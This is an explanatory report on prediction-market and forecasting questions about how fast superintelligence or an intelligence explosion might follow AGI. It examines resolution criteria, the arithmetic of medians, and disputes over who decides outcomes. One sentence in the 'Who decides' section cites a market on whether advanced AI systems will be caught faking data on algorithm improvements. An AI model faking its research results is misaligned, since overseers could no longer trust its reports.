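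## Questions that start the clock at a disputed milestone

Metaculus also asks for the interval itself, so readers don't have to subtract one date from another. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by the user casens (2021), asks for the number of months from weak AGI to "the first superintelligent AI". Matthew Barnett had opened a similar question in May 2020, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, with "the first superintelligent oracle" as the end milestone. An oracle usually means an AI that answers questions but takes no actions of its own.

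Copies of the two question pages from 2024 and 2025 show the forecasts but not the resolution criteria, so it isn't clear what "superintelligent" means in either. It could mean matching the best humans at every task, or far exceeding them. Suppose weak AGI arrives in 2028, AI equals the best surgeon, mathematician and novelist in 2031, and it is far ahead of all three in 2036. The interval between weak AGI and superintelligence would be three years under the first definition and eight under the second.

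In *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum discussion of the site's dates, one participant reported that casens's question used "the same definition of strong AI" as the strong AGI question, but couldn't tell how it defined weak AGI. If this one person's reading is right, "superintelligent AI" in the question's title means strong AGI. The uncertainty about weak AGI, the starting milestone, matters just as much.

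### Two years of forecasts

The community forecast for casens's question, in months, was:

| Forecast made in | 25% | Median | 75% | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 142 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 120 | 320 |
| October 2025 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 | 332 |
| October 2026 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 117 | 357 |

The median interval fell by a third in two years. The median date for weak AGI was September or October 2027 in all three autumns, so a change in the expected start doesn't explain the fall. The 74 people who joined may have expected shorter intervals than existing forecasters did, or existing forecasters may have shortened their estimates.

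The forecast is also very wide. In October 2026 the middle half of the probability ran from eight months to almost ten years. The scale stops at 600 months, or fifty years. casens's question had 10.7% of the probability beyond that limit in November 2024, and Metaculus showed 12.1% there in July 2025. The median fell by a year over the same period, so forecasters as a group gave more weight to short intervals and slightly more to extremely long ones. Much of the 12.1% presumably stands for "never", because the scale has no separate option for it.

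Forecasts for the oracle moved less. The median was 19.7 months in December 2024, 19.1 in March 2025, 22.4 in October and 21.2 in November, with the March and November figures coming from Metaculus. This question's scale stops at 360 months, and about 15% of the probability was beyond that in March 2025.

The two forecasts don't fit together easily. If a superintelligent oracle counts as a superintelligent AI, the first superintelligent AI can't arrive after the first oracle. But in October 2025 the median was 22 months for the oracle and 33 for the AI. Casens's definition may require more than answering questions well. The upper quartiles were in the opposite order, at 159 months for the oracle and 135 for the AI. Forecasters would produce both results if they believed that an oracle is easier to build but that companies might never build one because they prefer to sell systems that act.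 The two questions also had different numbers of forecasters (240 and 332), so the mismatch may exist only because different people answered.

### Superintelligence before strong AGI

At the end of October 2025, the median date in Anthony's weak AGI question was 17 October 2027. Adding 32.8 months gives July 2030 for superintelligence, but the median for strong AGI was June 2033. Metaculus forecasts therefore appeared to put superintelligence almost three years before strong AGI, which only requires a system to pass tests that some humans can pass.

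Readers had noticed this kind of mismatch before. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion about careers, someone was puzzled that forecasts put strong AGI 11 years after weak AGI but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. A reply said people had already pointed out the inconsistency at least twice. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses a later version, with 57 months between the weak and strong dates and 25.8 months in casens's question.

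The forecasts have not always put superintelligence before strong AGI. In November 2024, weak AGI was forecast for October 2027 and superintelligence 42 months after that, in April 2031. The median for strong AGI in February 2025 was April 2030, so strong AGI came first, as expected. In October 2026, the forecasts again put superintelligence first, but only by ten months (January 2030 against November 2030).

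**The arithmetic of medians.** Adding two medians is as unreliable as subtracting them, and one commenter in the forum discussion suggested this as part of the explanation. The published quartiles show how large the effect could be. Take the quartiles and median of each October 2025 forecast as three equally likely values, and suppose that the length of the interval doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives. Superintelligence then has nine equally likely dates:

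| Weak AGI | 9 months later | 33 months later | 135 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | July 2037 |
| October 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 | January 2039 |
| May 2031 | February 2032 | February 2034 | August 2042 |

Adding the medians gives July 2030, the date in the middle cell, but the true median is February 2032. Five of the nine dates are later than July 2030 and only three are earlier. The long delays are much further above the medians than the short ones are below them, so they make the combined date later.

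The three quartile values given for each forecast don't show the extremes. A rough calculation that fits smooth curves through the quartiles puts the median date for superintelligence at about mid-2033, which is also when the forecasters expected strong AGI. With the October 2026 figures, the same calculation gives 2032, more than a year after the expected date for strong AGI.

So the arithmetic alone could account for the whole mismatch, but only if the interval is unrelated to the start date. If a later weak AGI always meant a correspondingly longer interval, adding the medians would give the right answer, and superintelligence really would come first in the forecasts. Metaculus doesn't collect forecasters' views on how the interval and the start date are related.

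In October 2026, Metaculus counted 357 forecasters on casens's question and 1,900 on the strong AGI question, so more than four-fifths of the strong AGI forecasters had not answered casens's. People who choose to forecast the arrival of superintelligence may also take a fast takeoff more seriously than most. Some of the forecasts on casens's question are probably old, since it gained two comments in a year while the weak AGI question gained 117.

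A commenter in the forum discussion suggested that there might be unexploited arbitrage, meaning a profit for anyone who bets against the contradiction. On a prediction market, traders can make that bet by buying in one place and selling in the other. Metaculus has no trading and scores each question separately, so a forecaster who spots the mismatch has little reason to correct it. Metaculus could test this explanation by publishing the strong AGI median for the people who also answered casens's question.

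Strong AGI requires a robot that can assemble a model car, whereas superintelligence might not. An AI confined to a data centre could therefore be superintelligent years before strong AGI arrived. But an AI far better than any human engineer would presumably pass the car test in less than three years, even with today's robotic hands, because the test needs only one successful demonstration. A longer wait is more believable if "superintelligent" means only as good as the best humans.

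Casens's question is also tagged "RoboCup", the name of a football tournament for robots. The tag suggests that the question includes physical skills among its criteria. If so, the need for capable robots would delay both milestones.

A superintelligent AI would not necessarily have passed the strong AGI tests. It might refuse to pretend to be human, or its developers might see no point in running an old programming benchmark. Forecasters who expect this could put strong AGI after superintelligence without contradicting themselves. Like the robot explanation, this one fails if the two questions share a definition, because the end milestones would then be the same event.

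The arithmetic is the most convincing of the four because anyone can check it against published figures and it doesn't depend on what "superintelligent" means. The other three could still increase or reduce the mismatch.

### Two defensible start dates

The interval in these questions depends on the date assigned to weak AGI, and forecasters disagree about how literally to read the tests for it. Deciding late doesn't by itself change the interval, since judges in 2029 can still choose a date in 2027. But each day later they date the milestone shortens the interval by a day.

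For example, suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 that passes the written tests and convinces most judges in conversation. Most experts call it weak AGI. Nobody tries *Montezuma's Revenge* until September 2029, when a hobbyist gets a newer model through all 24 rooms. The interval then depends on which event counts as the start:

| Start of the clock | Superintelligence in March 2030 | Superintelligence in June 2029 |
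| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2027, the release | 36 months | 27 months |
| September 2029, the Atari game | 6 months | −3 months |

Both start dates are defensible, since the release matches the question's intent and the hobbyist's run meets its literal wording. If superintelligence arrives in March 2030, counting from the release gives an interval slightly above the October 2026 median, while counting from the hobbyist's run gives one below the lower quartile. Depending on the date chosen, someone who knew only the official result would conclude that takeoff was either about as fast as forecasters expected or much faster, even though AI progress was the same in both cases.

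The scale for casens's question starts at 0.033 months, or one day, so forecasters can't enter minus three months. They can only put probability below the lower limit, where the community had 1.2% in July 2025. That is very little if the Atari test counts toward the starting milestone and nobody is in a hurry to run it, so most forecasters probably had a looser milestone in mind or hadn't considered the problem.

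A forecaster who knew everything that would happen up to March 2030, except which start date would count, should put half her probability on six months and half on 36 months. Someone who saw only her forecast might think she was unsure how fast AI would improve. Some of the spread in the published forecast may come from uncertainty about the start date.

People already disagree about when the interval starts. The tester of OpenAI's web-browsing agent who considered the weak AGI question "resolved in spirit" dated that to 2020. If he is right, the interval is at least six years, because superintelligence had not arrived by October 2026. That would rule out intervals shorter than six years, which held about two thirds of the community's probability, interpolating between the published quartiles. Those shorter intervals are still possible for anyone who insists on the Atari game requirement,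 because under that reading the interval has not begun.

A developer could settle the matter by credibly announcing that its system meets the criteria, but developers have not always been eager to call their systems AGI. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved No.

Metaculus has other questions with the same weakness, including a series that begins "Five years after AGI". In October 2026, the median forecasts were that 39.7% of the US population would be in work five years after AGI, according to 28 forecasters, and that the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year. If judges date AGI three years later, jobs and growth are also measured three years later, after more AI progress, so any effect on them will probably look larger. The same AI progress can therefore look like a faster takeoff in casens's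 question and seem to have larger effects in these if judges choose a later start.

### Starting the clock by vote

Some Manifold markets don't use lists of tests. In one, traders bet on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, and the site's users vote on when each has arrived. The market's creator complains that in other markets one person picks the criteria and the community has no say.

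Users vote in a monthly poll on whether weak AGI has arrived. The poll doesn't define AGI, except that a weak system needn't manipulate the physical world. A second poll, with almost the same question about weak superintelligence, was planned to start in September 2024. The clock starts in the first month when the AGI poll has more Yes votes than No votes. The market resolves No if seven or more months then pass before the superintelligence poll has a Yes majority, and Yes otherwise.

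With this method, nobody has to run a test for a defunct contest, each month's result is clear, and a delay in robotics can't put the milestones in the wrong order because both leave out physical work. However, the market measures when people change their minds. Suppose AGI arrives in January 2027 but most users don't accept this until January 2029. Superintelligence also arrives in January 2029, and is so obvious that users accept it by May. The official interval would be four months, although the real one is two years.

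Voters' standards can also be much lower than those in the Metaculus question. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and its creator's trendline projected that a majority would think so in February 2025. In November 2024, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was October 2027. That is 32 months after the trendline's date, a gap about as long as the whole interval that casens's question measures.

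The "first month" rule also makes the clock likely to start early. Suppose the share of users who think AGI exists stays at 45%, and 100 randomly chosen users vote each month. The chance of a Yes majority in any one month is about 13%, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is over 80%. Real polls would vary less if the same people voted every time. The rules also don't stop traders from voting, so someone holding Yes shares would profit from voting that superintelligence exists soon after the clock starts, even if she didn't believe it.

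The market resolves Yes if the superintelligence poll passes before the AGI poll, an outcome the market's creator calls a contradiction. The rule makes arithmetic sense, since a negative interval is shorter than six months, and it covers a case that the Metaculus scale leaves out. But such a result would show that voters had a higher standard for "AGI" than for "superintelligence", and traders who bet on a slow takeoff would lose their stakes because of that difference.

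Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* relies on general consensus, rather than a poll, to decide what counts as AGI. For a take-off to count as fast, superintelligence must follow within six months of the first AGI and directly cause major social, political or environmental change in the same six months. The first AGI may itself be the superintelligence, making the interval zero. If experts take a year to agree that a system was AGI, the six-month period will have ended before its start date is settled.

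Its prices were also inconsistent at one point, implying a 20% chance of a fast takeoff before 2030 and an 84% chance of one after 2030 or never, which add up to 104%. "Before 2025" was at 1.3% and "before 2026" at 1.2%, although any takeoff before 2025 is also before 2026. Unlike Metaculus users, traders could have made a little play money by correcting these errors, but the market was probably too small for many to bother.

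### What an early start would tell forecasters

The start date is also evidence about the conditions in which takeoff would happen. If weak AGI arrives in 2027, present methods were good enough, investors kept funding the work and no government stopped it. Most of this would probably still be true a year later, which favours a short interval. If weak AGI arrives in 2045, something held AI back for many years, perhaps a ban, a war or a missing idea. A ban or a war could also slow progress after that.

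A late start could also mean a short interval, if computing power kept growing while researchers looked for the missing idea. Which effect is stronger also matters for the puzzle about strong AGI. If late starts usually come with long intervals, the true median for superintelligence is close to the sum of the medians, and the wrong order is harder to explain away. If they usually come with short intervals, the true median could be even later than the nine-date table suggests.

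A single forecast on Casens's question covers all these scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks early and late starts are equally likely, and puts the chance of superintelligence within 28 months at 70% after an early start and 30% after a late one. Her overall probability is 50%, so her median is 28 months. If weak AGI then arrives early, her probability rises to 70% and her median gets shorter, though she has learned only the start date. The published median is therefore a forecast for people who don't yet know when the clock starts.

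How a forecaster should respond to an early start date depends on why it was early. Suppose she expects weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence in January 2030, 28 months later, but judges date weak AGI to September 2026. If they did so because they waived the Atari test, she has learned nothing about the technology. She should still expect superintelligence in January 2030, so her interval should grow to 40 months. If a system really passed all four tests a year sooner than she expected, she should expect superintelligence sooner too. Moving that forecast up by a year would keep the interval at 28 months, and moving it up by more would shorten it.

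When the clock starts can also depend on who builds the system, because the weak AGI question counts only systems that someone has publicly described. Metaculus forecasters give an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. A company usually wants customers to hear about its product, but a government might keep a system secret for two years. The clock would then start only once the system was made public, when the project might already be most of the way to superintelligence.

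A literal start could be informative in a similar way. The four tests may go unfinished until AI agents are cheap and capable enough for a hobbyist to have one organise them all in an afternoon. Such agents would probably already be well beyond weak AGI. A forecaster who expects this should predict a short interval, even if she thinks AI will improve slowly.

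## Prediction markets on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Some forecasting questions are directly about an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems), rather than the time between two milestones. The criteria for resolving them Yes vary widely and include a company's announcement, a share of research that AI does without humans, a measured rate of progress, or an outcome so large that observers agree afterwards on what happened.

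### A company's announcement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous AI abilities, has included two thresholds for self-improvement since April 2025. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes both in full. A model reaches High when its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as evidence either "a superhuman research scientist agent" or a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

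In *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025), Metaculus asks when OpenAI will first report that an AI has reached each level. In November 2025, its 45 forecasters put High at December 2028 and Critical at September 2031. On Manifold's copy of the High question, which only three people had traded, the price was 46% for "before H1 2028" and 59% for "before H2 2028". The labels don't show whether "before H1" means before that half-year starts or before it ends, so every date on that market is uncertain by six months.

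Both questions depend on what OpenAI reports. A High report needn't mean an explosion is near, since researchers with excellent assistants may still spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish. Even Critical doesn't strictly require any acceleration, because a superhuman research agent would count as soon as it existed, before it had improved anything. An explosion at Anthropic or Google wouldn't count for either question. OpenAI could also drop the category before the Metaculus question closes in 2041, much as it replaced an older category, Model Autonomy, with self-improvement.

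Company reports make questions easy to settle. The Metaculus question *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025* resolved Yes after OpenAI reported that level. But a model could reach Medium autonomy by doing well-specified coding tasks on a toy project, so OpenAI risked little by reporting it. A report of fully automated research would matter far more to regulators and investors.

The closest real-money equivalents seem to be markets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, though their rules mention neither self-improvement nor superintelligence. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reprints Polymarket's rules, which require OpenAI or an official representative to announce by the end of 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI. The price on 3 June was 12%. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives Kalshi's version, whose only statement about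 evidence is "Outcome verified from OpenAI". Kalshi's prices in April 2026 were 15% for an announcement before 2027 and 44% for one before 2030.

People can easily settle a market that depends on what they say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would say. OpenAI's leaders could settle the AGI markets almost as easily by declaring that a product they already sell meets their definition. They could also build something far more capable without announcing it.

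### Research without humans

Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* concerns the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026. It resolves Yes if three judges find that AI agents produced at least ten of them from a single high-level goal, with human help that would fit into "fewer than 10 short natural-language instructions". The price was 11% in March 2026.

An AI that took over research in January 2027 would come too late to count, despite the market's title. Published papers are also an odd way to measure an intelligence explosion. One of the market's examples of a research goal is to find out whether narrow training can make a language model misbehave broadly. Agents could write ten excellent papers on questions like this without making AI any more capable. If a company automated all the research behind its next model but published none of it, the market could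 still resolve No.

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* sets a stricter test of autonomy. A single system must find and make a change to its own training, architecture or method of producing answers that improves its score on a standard benchmark by at least 5%. It must do this three times in a row with no human intervention in between. As of March 2026, two traders had put the probability of success at 12% before October 2026 and 50% before December 2029.

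Three gains of 5% multiply to about 16% (1.05³ ≈ 1.16). A system might reach that total by fixing a few careless errors in its own code, and then stop improving. A very good system might be unable to qualify, because a score that starts above 86% can't rise by 16% without passing 100%. A cautious company would also have an engineer approve each change, which would disqualify even a very fast loop.

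Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* has the phrase "Self-Improving AI" in its title, but the AI only has to beat the average human AI researcher, working without AI, in one field of research. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, counts as a field, so an AI could qualify by explaining other models without improving any. Traders gave a 60% chance that an AI would qualify before 2030.

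A few markets follow *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion. In *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) announced a Metaculus series on the scenario's milestones. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* covers its claim about coding. To resolve Yes, the market requires an AI agent that can replace any human developer in all their technical work, but its author exempted work specific to AI research. In the scenario, that work drives the intelligence explosion, so the market could resolve Yes without an explosion.

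### A measured rate of progress

Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* sets two conditions. Better software must make AI at least 100 times more capable for the same hardware and training budget within some five-year period. AI must also supply roughly 50–80% or more of the "brainpower" in research at leading labs by the later part of that period. Seven traders had put the chance at 66% by February 2026.

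A steady 2.5-fold gain each year, with no acceleration, is enough to produce a hundredfold gain over five years. The market excludes algorithmic progress at "roughly historical rates". If software was already improving 2.5-fold a year before the market opened, continued progress at that rate would reach the hundredfold threshold but still not count.

The share has a similar problem. If people contribute as much as before and AI supplies half of the total, the total doubles. If AI supplies 80%, the total is five times as large. In general, a share *s* multiplies the total by 1/(1 − *s*). A share of 50–80% therefore implies a 2–5× increase, but the same list excludes AI tools that raise researchers' productivity "2–5×" without creating a feedback loop. A judge couldn't use the two numbers to tell an explosion from moderate automation, so the result would depend on whether the judge thinks AI's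 discoveries are quickly leading to further discoveries.

Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* requires capability to double at ever shorter intervals, rather than the regular intervals of exponential growth, for at least five years. AI itself must be largely responsible for this growth. In December 2025, the price was 48% and the market had a single trader.

Superexponential growth can be undramatic. If some measure of capability grows 2-fold in one year, then 2.1-fold, 2.2-fold, 2.3-fold and 2.4-fold in the next four, it ends 51 times higher, compared with 32 times higher under steady doubling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws a related mathematical distinction between growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a fixed date and growth that does. It finds that the second kind is harder to achieve than recent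 economic models suggest. The market covers both kinds, though only the second resembles the popular picture of an explosion.

Its requirement that the acceleration last at least five years could also rule out the most extreme case. If AI research sped up so much that it reached the limits of existing computers in 18 months, the market should resolve No because the acceleration was too short. The software market is based on the total gain over five years, so it would count the same event if the gain was a hundredfold and AI was doing most of the research.

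The market requires only a "reasonable" measure of capability. If an index grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and researchers might reasonably publish either. Two judges could therefore also look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether growth had accelerated because they chose different measures.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?* requires the model to go through several clear rounds of improvement, with each version better than the last at making further improvements. It does not use a general measure of progress. The question allows existing techniques and changes to the software around the model. The whole demonstration must use less than 3% of the computing power used to train GPT-5.

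The author set the 3% limit after a trader asked whether 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% would count, saying that anything larger would be implausible to measure. By the end of 2023 he expected that improving GPT-5 by a full generation would take 50–100% of the original computing power, but he kept the rule because he thought early signs would appear at a much smaller scale. If he was wrong about that, the market could have resolved No even if GPT-5 was capable of self-improvement that used more computing power than the limit allowed.

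### Agreement after the event

Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* requires AI to reach AGI and enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement that leads it to "vastly exceed human-level capabilities in most cognitive domains" and change society profoundly. Humans may still help, and a short burst followed by a plateau doesn't count. The market's probability rose from 59% in January 2025 to 78% that October, when Manifold showed 15 traders.

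The rules are unclear about how much must have happened by the deadline. AI needn't have reached superintelligence by 2035, as long as there are "clear indications" that it is heading there. One type of evidence is a breakthrough that most experts see as a sign that superintelligence is coming. The market could therefore resolve Yes because experts expect an explosion, even if they are wrong. It could also resolve No despite a real explosion, since an AI kept inside a laboratory might improve itself for a year before it affected society.

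The standard can be much lower than this. Manifold's *Major progress will be made on building AI systems* was about AI that can autonomously build better AI, and took its wording from Rob Toews's list of predictions for 2025 in *Forbes*. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's own verdict on his prediction, even if everyone else disagreed. In September 2025 the market's probability was 74%.

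### The same facts under each wording

The same evidence can count very differently under these questions, as four claims from 2026 show. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining.

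The two Anthropic findings are consistent. If Claude supplied 26% of the total effort and people did as much as before, the total would be 1.35 times what people could do alone (1/0.74), well short of double. But "leading" a project may not mean doing most of it, so this is only a rough check.

| Question | Result on these facts | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Major progress" on AI that builds better AI, if it had covered 2026 | Probably yes | A rise from under 1% to 26% is easy to call major |
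| OpenAI reports High | Unclear | An intern may fall short of a mid-career engineer |
| OpenAI reports Critical | No | People still direct the research |
| OpenAI announces AGI | No | An intern is not AGI |
| Ten of the top 20 papers | Unclear, leaning no | The papers don't exist yet |
| Three self-improvement cycles | No | None of the claims is about unaided cycles |
| Software explosion by 2040 | Not so far | AI's share is too low, and five years haven't passed |
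| Five years of superexponential growth | Unclear | Nobody has chosen the measure |
| GPT-5 can improve itself | Unclear | The claims concern later systems |
| Intelligence explosion before 2035 | Not so far | The loop doesn't sustain itself |

The High threshold is the most borderline case. OpenAI doesn't appear to have declared it reached by October 2026, and calling a system an intern isn't reporting a risk level. Because the question resolves on OpenAI's report, OpenAI itself would have to say that an intern for every researcher is worth as much as a mid-career assistant for each, though a judge who followed the spirit of the question might accept that.

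Anthropic's 26% also gives a rough forecast for the market on published papers. If each of the top 20 papers had a 26% chance of being the work of an autonomous agent, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more would be about 2%. At 50% per paper, the chance would be 59%. Claude's share was rising quickly, so 26% could be too low for December. It could also be too high, because a project that Claude leads under supervision may involve far more than ten human instructions.

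The market on an explosion before 2035 accepts "clear reports of self-improvement" with limited human assistance, but it also requires AGI and accelerating gains. An AI leading a quarter of one company's research implies neither, so it isn't enough for a Yes. The finding by Cunningham and colleagues counts against a Yes on this market more directly than on any other in the table.

### Who decides

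The creator of the GPT-5 market once added other AI systems to its scope. A trader objected that the change made Yes more likely and that the creator held 98% of the roughly 18,200 Yes shares. The creator removed the change, said he would open a separate market, and offered to appoint an outside arbiter. Under the broader scope, the claims of 2026 might have been relevant to the outcome. In February 2026, six months after GPT-5's release, Manifold still listed the market as open at 16%, compared with 15% in November 2024, although under its rules it was due to close as soon as someone could evaluate the model.

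The market also begins with "If there is a GPT-5", followed by a requirement that it improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3. The author later said this was his own assumption and not part of the resolution criteria. If GPT-5 was a smaller step, some traders will expect the market to resolve No and others N/A.

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had a similar dispute about whether GPT-4o would "remain" free. It wasn't free, so the market's creator resolved No. A trader argued for N/A, because something that isn't free at the start of a year can't remain free at its end. The creator replied that GPT-4o had been free until August 2025 and kept his ruling, although that date seems to support the trader.

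The creator of the autonomous research market has a $1,000 side bet on No and also trades in the market. He has promised to follow the decision of three judges, but in March 2026 he had named only one and listed the other two as "TBD", so traders were betting on the opinions of people they couldn't identify. The judges will also have to find out how each paper was produced, which its authors may not disclose.

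Kalshi's staff don't usually have this kind of personal stake, but they can be very literal. They settled a market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars using the first figures the *New York Times* published, and didn't change the result when the paper reported higher figures the next day.

On Polymarket, UMA token holders who vote with the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so voters try to predict how everyone else will vote. The truth is usually the easiest answer to coordinate on. Astral Codex Ten describes a case where this failed, in a market on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. Holders of Yes shares pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No two minutes before voting ended, saw that voters had no time to switch, and changed the recommendation to Yes.

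A vote on an AGI announcement could also go wrong if the result depended on how reporters worded their headlines. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most news organisations at first declined to call his jacket a suit, and the token holders ruled No. Later, reporters began using the word, and voters switched sides several times before settling on No again. A similar problem might arise if an OpenAI executive said on a podcast that the company "basically" had AGI.

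AI companies have the best evidence about self-improvement and the most to gain or lose from what they say about it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suggests that employees of these companies should find it fairly easy to recognise full automation of AI research, while a public verdict could take longer if the companies don't release their strongest models. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much research Claude leads, so a judge who relied on Anthropic's 26% figure would partly be relying on Claude. In March 2026, traders in a related Manifold market gave a 53% chance that people would catch advanced AI systems faking data on algorithm improvements by the end of 2035.

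Employees of AI labs could also bet on what they know. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but makes prices more accurate. Few people outside a lab can see whether a feedback loop has started, so an insider's bet might be the first public sign.

In Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, an AI writes the rules and decides the results, and it judges each company's claim to have AGI by that company's own definition. Its example for Anthropic was reaching high levels of "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)". The AI got both the name and the meaning wrong, since ASL stands for AI Safety Level and refers to the precautions a model needs.

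### How much to leave to the judge

Strict rules can force a judge to accept a result known to be false. One Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map briefly showed the town as captured, and the market resolved Yes. The institute later called the change unauthorised. Benchmarks can create the same problem. If a system raised its score by finding the answers to the test, a judge applying the three-cycle market's rules strictly might count the gain as an improvement, although the market's requirement for independent verification should make this less likely.

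A flexible judge could throw out such a result. They could also accept an agent that needed eleven instructions instead of nine, or an 18-month explosion that the five-year rule would exclude. Astral Codex Ten observes that the rules of prediction markets keep getting more detailed, yet cases that nobody foresaw still come up. Self-improvement is likely to produce more of these cases than most subjects, because nobody knows what it will look like.

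The argument for fixed rules is stronger when the judge has money at stake or traders can't tell what the judge believes. A trader in the GPT-5 market needed to know how much computing power would count, so a number was more useful to her than a promise to be fair. The software explosion market limits the judge's discretion in another way, by requiring a No if it is unclear whether AI-driven research caused the progress. Traders know in advance which side wins when the evidence is mixed, but the rule makes the price underestimate the probability of an explosion.

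The best way to write these questions is probably to specify as much as possible in advance, such as which systems count and how much computing power they may use, and to let named judges who hold no shares in the market decide what counts as an "explosion". None of the markets described here does all of this.

### When a Yes is worth little to the winner

One trader in the Manifold market on *AI 2027*'s coding claim wrote, "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." Betting No makes sense for a trader who expects to be unable to use any winnings if the answer is Yes, but it distorts the price.

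Suppose a trader thinks an intelligence explosion has a 40% chance of happening, and that money would be useless to her in half of the cases where it does. A Yes share then benefits her in 20% of possible futures and a No share in 60%. She can ignore the remaining 20%, because the money she stakes would be useless there too, so she should pay at most 25 cents (20/80) for a Yes share that pays $1. By the same reasoning, a market price of 15 cents would be consistent with traders who believe the chance is 26%. If they thought money would be useless after every explosion, the price could be near zero however likely they thought an explosion was.

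The distortion can also raise the price a trader will pay above her probability estimate. A trader who expects to lose her job in an intelligence explosion, but expects the economy to keep working, may value a dollar more if the explosion happens. If each dollar would then be worth one and a half times as much to her, she should pay up to 50 cents for a Yes share even though she thinks the probability is 40%.

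Most of these markets use play money, so the effect is probably weaker. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets* argues that when traders can't benefit from a Yes, a market becomes a poll in which people with more play money get more votes. Manifold's prices for an intelligence explosion don't look depressed, at 66% for the software version and 78% for the version with a 2035 deadline. Those markets had only 7 and 15 traders, so the prices are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

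This problem should affect the real-money markets on an AGI announcement least, because banks could keep operating normally after OpenAI announced AGI. Polymarket's 12% therefore mostly reflects doubt that OpenAI will make the announcement, and it can't be adjusted to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion.

Proof of an intelligence explosion can also arrive after a market's deadline. The GPT-5 market's creator expected that the public wouldn't know about self-improvement when it began. If an explosion has a 30% chance of starting before 2035, and a third of such explosions would still be secret at the deadline, a market with that deadline should trade at 20%. The software explosion market reduces this problem by letting its judge wait for studies published after 2040. Waiting has drawbacks too, and the extreme case is Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently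 long period*, which closes in 2300. Its creator was still asking traders to help define "superintelligence" when the price was 64%.

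## The Forecasting Research Institute's panel questions on rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is trying to both recruit experts and score them, whereas AI Impacts surveys experts without scoring them and Metaculus scores anyone who chooses to take part. About once a month since June 2025, FRI has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who work in computer science, economics, the AI industry or policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. FRI pays each expert $2,000 for a full year of surveys and plans to give prizes for accuracy.

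LEAP's main question about fast progress, from its first survey, is "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". Each forecaster gives three percentages that add up to 100. FRI will settle the question by asking the panel to choose a scenario in December 2030. If LEAP no longer exists, FRI will recruit a similar panel.

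### Three scenarios for 2030

FRI describes each scenario in several paragraphs. These are some of the abilities in each:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people still make nearly all breakthroughs | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | About half of 8-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
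| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

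In the rapid scenario, AI also outperforms every bookkeeper and paralegal, makes a Grammy-worthy album, and runs a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive would.

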